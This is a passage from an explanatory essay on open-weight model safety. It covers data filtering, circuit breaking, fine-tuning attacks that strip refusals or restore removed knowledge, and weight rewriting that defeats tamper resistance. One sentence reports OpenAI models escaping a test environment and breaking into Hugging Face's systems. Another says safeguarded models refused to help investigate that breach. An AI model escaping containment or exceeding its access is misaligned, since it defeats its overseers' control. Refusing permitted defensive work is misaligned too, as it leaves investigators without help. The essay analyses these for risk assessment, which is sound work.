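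Filtering was also harder to undo by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores at all. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by mistake, unless the records contain it.

An attack of ten thousand steps is still small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Retraining the model, which sets the upper limit on an attacker's effort, would take about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good training text. The quiz and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be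 harder to assemble.

The need for data could plausibly hold back a lone attacker, but it protects a released model only until someone shares a suitable collection. EleutherAI claims resistance, not robustness, and hopes that resistance will be enough against people who have little data. The project's two lead researchers and their colleagues are more doubtful in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). They write that it isn't clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier to misuse, or how much of an obstacle getting the data would be.

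### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with it.

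This is a serious gap because many models can now search the web and put what they find into their own prompts. A developer who hosts a model can monitor or block its searches, but cannot control the tools that people connect to a downloaded copy.

The researchers combined filtering with circuit breaking, which made the models bad at using the abstracts even when an abstract contained the answer. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination the researchers tried.

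The test made the attacker's task easier in one respect, because someone had already found an abstract containing each answer. A person who can find the right passage may not need a model to repeat it. The greater worry is a model that finds and combines many passages for someone who wouldn't know where to look. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a filtered model, like a novice, might search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

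The same gap can be useful in a hosted model. The company could keep the sensitive facts in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. It could also withdraw that access later, which is impossible for knowledge in published weights.

### How quickly other filtered models relearn

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper called the result a proof of concept. Later experiments found that filtering weakens a model in the chosen subject, but their results differ on how long the weakness lasts.

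In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which did less damage to related subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

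Relearning was faster than that very large gap at release would suggest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, fine-tuned similar models on medical papers until they could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, if it had been trained on filtered documents, and 230,000 if it had been trained with individual words removed.

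These figures look much worse than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens failed to restore the biology scores, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their vocabulary and style, which wouldn't help it much in an exam.

Glarou and Jaggi got better results by adding active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This factor was three in their smallest model and grew with model size. By the end of the longest attacks, though, the suppressed model had no advantage on medical exam questions over the model whose training data had individual words removed.

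Filtering has also been tested on specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The models got worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger models took more computation to restore, both in total and as a share of the computation used to train them, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrank as models grew. So nobody can yet say with confidence how well filtering would protect a much larger model.

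### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Rosati and colleagues asked whether information missing from a model at release could supply a certificate, a guaranteed minimum number of training steps for every attack in a stated family. In October 2026 they proved that how little a model knows at release can't guarantee anything useful about how fast it can learn.

They measured what a model contains by its mutual information. If Y is the correct answer to a question and Z is what the model computes, this is

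I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z. If the result is zero, nobody can work out anything about the answer from Z, however clever the method.

One of their examples needs only two weights, a and b. The model multiplies its input x by both, so its output is abx. The input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the ability that the developer wants to withhold is returning x unchanged. Consider two versions of this model:

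- a = 0 and b = 1
- a = 0 and b = 0

Both always output 0. Seeing that output leaves the observer with the same one bit of uncertainty as before, so the mutual information is zero in both cases.

Now an attacker trains each version to return x. The squared error is ½(ab − 1)², and one training step of size 1 adds (1 − ab) × b to a and (1 − ab) × a to b. In the version with b = 1, the first step raises a from 0 to 1 and leaves b at 1, so the model now returns x. In the version with b = 0, both additions are zero, so training by this method never changes the model.

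A certificate that depends only on information must give both versions the same lower bound on the number of steps an attacker needs. One version recovers in a single step, so the bound can't be more than 1, which makes it worthless.

The proof also covers perfect filtering, where the weights contain no information about the removed documents. Even then, the permitted documents may have taught the model most of what it needs to learn the subject quickly. Similarly, a chemistry student can get through a new chemistry textbook much faster than someone who has never studied science.

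A model can also retain information after it seems to have lost an ability. In another example, a model with one weight is trained once on a forbidden answer, either +1 or −1, and then on harmless examples that each shrink the weight by a tenth. If the first step moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, fifty harmless steps reduce its size to about 0.0005. The output is then almost zero, so a test of behaviour would find almost nothing, but the output's sign still reveals the forbidden answer in full.

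This rules out only the argument that a model must be slow to relearn something because it contains no information about it. It does not prove that filtering is useless, or that a real language model will relearn a subject in one step.

### The retest of the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues also tested two of the models that O'Brien's group had published, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. Without further training or data, they rewrote some of the weights so that every answer stayed the same but the model responded differently to training. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,173 quiz questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 held-back questions. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the number of steps, which is the median.

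| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rewriting, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. The last row may be more worrying for anyone who evaluates safeguards, because a developer could make an unfiltered model look tamper-resistant in a test like this without removing any knowledge.

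The researchers conclude that the resistance in the original study was "simply" an artifact of how the weights represented the model, and that filtering itself may add little or no resistance. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit this conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

The narrower conclusion is easier to defend because the experiment covers one family of models, with three runs for each version, and lasts 293 steps, while the original attack lasted up to 10,000. It also trains the models on quiz questions instead of scientific papers. On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just trained on, rewriting reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6.0. Those differences are uncertain because there were only 100 new questions.

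The retest used all 1,273 quiz questions, including those O'Brien's group had excluded as too easy to guess. The published filtered model finished at 45.3%, almost exactly the score from always choosing the longest answer. Some of the apparent relearning may therefore be the model getting better at taking the quiz.

The comparison is also lopsided because it included a faster filtered model and a slower unfiltered one, but no faster unfiltered one. An attacker who can speed up a filtered model can presumably try the same with an unfiltered one, so the fairest test would compare the fastest version of each. Filtering might still have an advantage in that test.

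Even so, the result puts the burden of proof on those who want to rely on filtering. The original tests used the weights only as the researchers had published them, but an attacker isn't limited to that form. EleutherAI had invited others to look for conditions in which filtering resists tampering less well, and this is one. O'Brien's group doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Its members had expressed doubts about whether resistance can ever be high enough, but they did so two months before the retest.

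### What a certificate would need

A valid certificate would have to cover the fastest version of a model that an attacker can reach by rewriting it, and bound how much progress any permitted attack can make from the first training step to the last. Measurements taken at release aren't enough, because a model's response to training changes as training proceeds.

The mathematics that Rosati and colleagues have so far shows how many training steps are enough for an attacker. Under certain conditions, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 1%, the error after t steps is at most 0.99^t of its original value, so 459 steps are enough to reduce it to a hundredth. A developer needs the opposite result, a number of steps that will never be enough, and nobody has one for a large language model.

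Cryptographers don't have such a proof for AES either, but a cipher's security level is a more useful claim because anyone who finds a more efficient attack lowers it by an amount that others can check. HAWK fell below its claimed level in this way. A faster attack on a shortened version of AES-128 did not change the security level of the full cipher.

The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are instead the length of the longest attack the researchers tried. A critic can't lower this figure in the same way without first agreeing with them on what counts as success. To refute the result directly, someone would have to bring a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's score in fewer steps, using the same papers and tests. The retest changed all of these conditions, so it reduces confidence in the figure but doesn't provide a new one.

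In that respect, it resembles Anthropic's result on structured lattices, which weakened an argument for trusting ML-KEM but did not change the estimate of how much computation breaking it would take. But ML-KEM still had an enormous security margin, while a filtered model has hardly any, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computation for the 10,000-step attack costs less than $100.

Organisations worried about structured lattices can add a second algorithm or switch to another one, and HAWK's designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it. The publisher of a filtered model, by contrast, can improve the filter only for the next model, which must be trained from the beginning. Anyone with a copy of the old model can still apply the new rewriting method to it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover a filtering mistake until the end of a long training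 run.

Publishing the *Deep Ignorance* models let outsiders find a weakness in the filtering method at almost no risk, as an open competition does for a cipher that nobody has deployed. The models are weaker than other open models of their size, and the knowledge that the researchers removed was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, counts filtering among the most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, but cautions that no current technique offers a hard guarantee.

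## gpt-oss and GLM-5.3: releasing weights that cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues point out that if testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

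A developer that cannot recall a model's weights has to check the model before releasing them. OpenAI did so by attacking its own model, gpt-oss. A year later, the Chinese developer Z.AI let selected partners try its model GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that a determined attacker will modify the model. They therefore trained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, and then tested it.

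The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Extra training that rewarded the model for complying brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, the researchers also trained it to search the web and gave it questions that drew on expert knowledge. For cybersecurity, they used puzzles from hacking contests. They used OpenAI's own training software, which few real attackers could match.

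They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time. The cybersecurity training barely helped. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

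Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This kind of experiment is much closer to cryptanalysis than a refusal test is, because the testers may change whatever an attacker could change. But it shows only what one team achieved, and a better attacker might achieve more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped further. That filter seems to have achieved little, though. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model without that reduction. O'Brien's group tried to remove the material on a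 subject altogether, which is a much stronger measure than halving it.

The estimate also covers only the training methods of August 2025, and the downloaded copies will still exist when better methods arrive.

### GLM-5.3: partners first, weights last

Z.AI's experience suggests that such an estimate can quickly go out of date. The company made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and changed only the later stages of training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 84.5% against 83.6%.

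Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had the starting point for a much better hacking tool. They lacked Z.AI's training methods and computing power, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Still, an assessment based only on GLM-5.2's performance at release would have underestimated that risk. OpenAI's finding that further training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking may also underestimate the risk from that model.

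Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Selected security partners first used the model in controlled environments. Z.AI then widened access through its own servers before publishing the weights.

The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 28 August on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The German site lists a minimum of 217 gigabytes of memory to run the model, far more than an ordinary PC has. By early September, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads, and other people had posted 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so the number of users is probably much lower. Even so, within about ten days Z.AI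 had no realistic way to recall the model.

The staged order let Z.AI cancel the release until the last day, and it gave the partners some time to find flaws in their own software before everyone had the same tool. It's hard to judge what else it achieved, because the model card lists capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation. Two weeks is also very short, given that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude found its weakness.

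GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. A large cloud company will probably comply, but a criminal has no reason to. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that they ended up in Chinese military projects anyway.

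OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction, requiring organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this contrast and the argument that followed. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models near this level would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he may still be right.

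The article suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat. In July, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best hosted models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. But in Z.AI's own tests, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, well below the newer GLM-5.3, so the institutes' finding may not apply to GLM-5.3.

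### Lower thresholds for open weights

Later in 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for deciding when to release weights. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together: where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it enables them to do, and how much harm society can withstand. They consider a release unacceptable when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. They give no formula for this comparison and leave it to the developer's overall judgement.

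The framework sets a lower capability threshold for open models than for hosted ones. A company that hosts a model can tolerate some dangerous ability because it can monitor requests, limit their number and close accounts. A publisher of weights can do none of this. Publication also gives the model to everyone, including groups with nearly the resources of an AI company, and those groups can remove a safeguard for everyone else.

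Tse and colleagues therefore recommend setting a lower danger threshold for open models when capability is measured on the model as released. They also tell developers to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did. These adjustments overlap, because a developer who has measured the model after such fine-tuning has already accounted for some of the extra danger. That developer then needs a lower threshold mainly because nobody can monitor the model's use.

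The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is green, and ready for full release, only if the risk stays acceptable for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm. A yellow model should get restricted or staged access, such as downloads for approved researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the release can't be reversed, so the framework offers only responses by the rest of society.

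Tse and colleagues give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and reach opposite decisions. A cryptographer, by contrast, can calculate how many bits to add to a key for a stronger margin. The framework is also voluntary, and it cites the GLM-5.3 release as a good example even though the model's developer, Z.AI, helped write the framework.

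### How long a cost barrier lasts

A simple calculation shows how strong a safeguard would have to be to last. Let C be the circumvention cost at release, B the attacker's budget, and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. It stays above the budget while C/r^t ≥ B, which means for

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

Two values of r come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. It estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3 a year, and that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplying these factors gives an r of 4.2, which falls to 1.4 if algorithms stop improving.

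The $10,000 budget in the table is an assumption. With r = 4.2, the cost of removing a safeguard stays above that budget for three years if it is $740,000 at release, because 4.2³ is about 74.

| Yearly factor r | Basis | Years until $740,000 falls to $10,000 | Cost at release needed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | hardware only | 12.8 | $27,000 |
| 4.2 | hardware and algorithms | 3.0 | $740,000 |
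| 10 | fast estimate for the price of using models | 1.9 | $10 million |
| 60 | very fast estimate for training computation | 1.1 | $2.2 billion |

The estimates for the last two rows are more recent. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists the algorithmic estimate alongside Epoch's figure and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three numbers are close, but Epoch's is based on the computation needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues start from the price of using one.

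The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, has published a far higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models of similar capability and finds that the training computation they need falls by a factor of about 60 a year. In a discussion of the estimate on the forum LessWrong, figures for some capability levels work out at 16 to 26, and one commenter finds even those slightly high. Together, the recent estimates suggest that 4.2 is a moderate figure for the yearly reduction in training computation and could well be too low.

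It is less clear that any of these rates applies to removing a safeguard. The released model stays the same size, so each step of fine-tuning gets cheaper mainly through better hardware. The number of steps depends on how good the attack is, and a new technique can cut it suddenly, as Rosati and colleagues did by rewriting a small model's weights. A developer might see the cost of removing a safeguard fall by a factor of 1.4 a year for several years, then fall tenfold because of a single paper.

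Removing the safeguards that researchers have tested costs far less than any of these figures. O'Brien's filtered model has about 7 billion parameters, and rough estimates of the computing cost of the 10,000-step attack on it range from under $100 (Maiwald and colleagues) to about $200. Even $200 is a fiftieth of the assumed budget, so the safeguard would provide no protection time. For it to last three years, removing it would have to cost about 140 times as much at r = 1.4, and 3,700 times as much at r = 4.2.

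This comparison somewhat understates the protection that filtering provides. The $200 attack did not fully restore the missing knowledge, and that figure excludes the cost of collecting suitable text. Larger models also cost more to fine-tune per step. But $10,000 is a small budget for anyone who could afford the laboratory that a biological attack might require.

Even a perfect safeguard would lose strength as the retraining ceiling falls. At r = 4.2, an equivalent model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $10,000 in under five years.

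For encrypted data, Mosca's inequality requires x + y ≤ z, where y is the time the owner needs to migrate. Nobody can migrate the copies of a released model, so the condition for its safeguard is simply

x ≤ z,

where x is the number of years it must hold and z the number until an attacker can afford to remove it. The shorter condition may look easier to meet, but it also means that the developer can't improve its position by acting faster after release. Substituting the earlier formula for z gives C ≥ B × r^x. If the safeguard has to hold for ten years against a $10,000 budget, removing it must cost $290,000 at release if r is 1.4, and about $17 billion if r is 4.2.

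### What a corrected version can do

The developer can still publish a corrected version, and many people will have good reasons to install it. If a flaw makes a medical assistant give wrong advice, the hospital that uses it wants the correction. A new version is usually more capable too, so people may adopt its improved safeguards without much thought. Someone who switched from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 for its coding ability also got any safety changes Z.AI had made.

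Even honest users can take a long time to update. A company that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one. Anyone using one of the 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 depends on a volunteer to compress the new version. Tse and colleagues warn that because many applications share a few base models, a single uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them.

A correction therefore helps mainly against accidents. Someone who uses an old model for phishing loses nothing by ignoring the update, and the people who receive the emails cannot control which version the sender runs.

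### Obsolescence and newer models

Old models fall out of use quickly. GLM-5.2 looked weak beside its successor within a couple of months. If misusers stop using old models as quickly as everyone else, it may hardly matter that the old weights remain available.

This argument works best where attackers and defenders compete directly. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. The argument works less well where the target doesn't change. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous substance, the explanation will be just as useful in ten years, even if the model seems outdated by then. Some misuse also needs only a model that is good enough for the task. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

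A misuser might also prefer a newer model, but many of the most capable ones are hosted, and their operators can monitor requests and close accounts. Someone who wants privacy may therefore prefer an older model on their own machine. People also trick hosted models into answering requests they would normally refuse, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

If the newer model is also open-weight, the old one probably adds little danger. But that only moves the problem to the newer release, and its developer could make the same excuse by pointing to the next one.

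### Marginal risk

Many defenders of open release argue that only marginal risk should count, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do. This standard is sensible for a single decision, because a developer who withholds something that anyone can already download gives up the benefits and prevents no harm. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

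OpenAI's comparison was also cautious, because it probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss would add. The researchers gave their own model extra training to make it more dangerous but tested rival open models without such training.

This standard lets the accepted level of danger rise when many developers apply it in turn. Suppose each may exceed the best existing open model by 5% on some measure of danger. If each does, the level is 63% higher after ten releases, although every developer followed the rule. The baseline never falls, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models. The least careful developer can also raise it for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* warns that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

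Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level if progress continues. Tse and colleagues still use marginal risk to guide how much testing a release needs, with the most for models that surpass the best hosted ones. They also want developers to review periodically how much a series of releases has raised total risk.

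### Adaptation and the benefits of openness

Society can also protect itself without controlling the models. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order, software makers can fix flaws, and schools can teach people to recognise manipulation. In the inequality, x is the time until these defences make the safeguard unnecessary, so a weak safeguard is more acceptable if society adapts faster.

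Open weights can speed up that work. Z.AI claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, in software that includes the Linux kernel. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models made them refuse to help.

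But finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and some equipment takes years to update or can't be updated at all. Tse and colleagues think openness lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and become available to attackers. A developer who counts on this adaptation is relying on other people to do the work, often without knowing whether they have started.

Most of the benefits of open weights are unrelated to defence. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Small companies can build on a strong model without paying to train one, and countries without a large AI industry depend less on a few foreign suppliers. The economic value is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software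 adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but it found few studies of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as concluding that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk.

Restricting downloads to approved users would preserve some of these benefits, especially for research, but a single leak would make the model public permanently. This restriction would also do less for people who value open weights for not requiring anyone's approval.

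Those users benefit because nobody can recall the weights. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later on the same model, and a hospital can keep using a system it has tested even if the developer shuts down or changes its prices. Anyone who builds on a hosted model has to accept the company's changes, including those that make the model worse.
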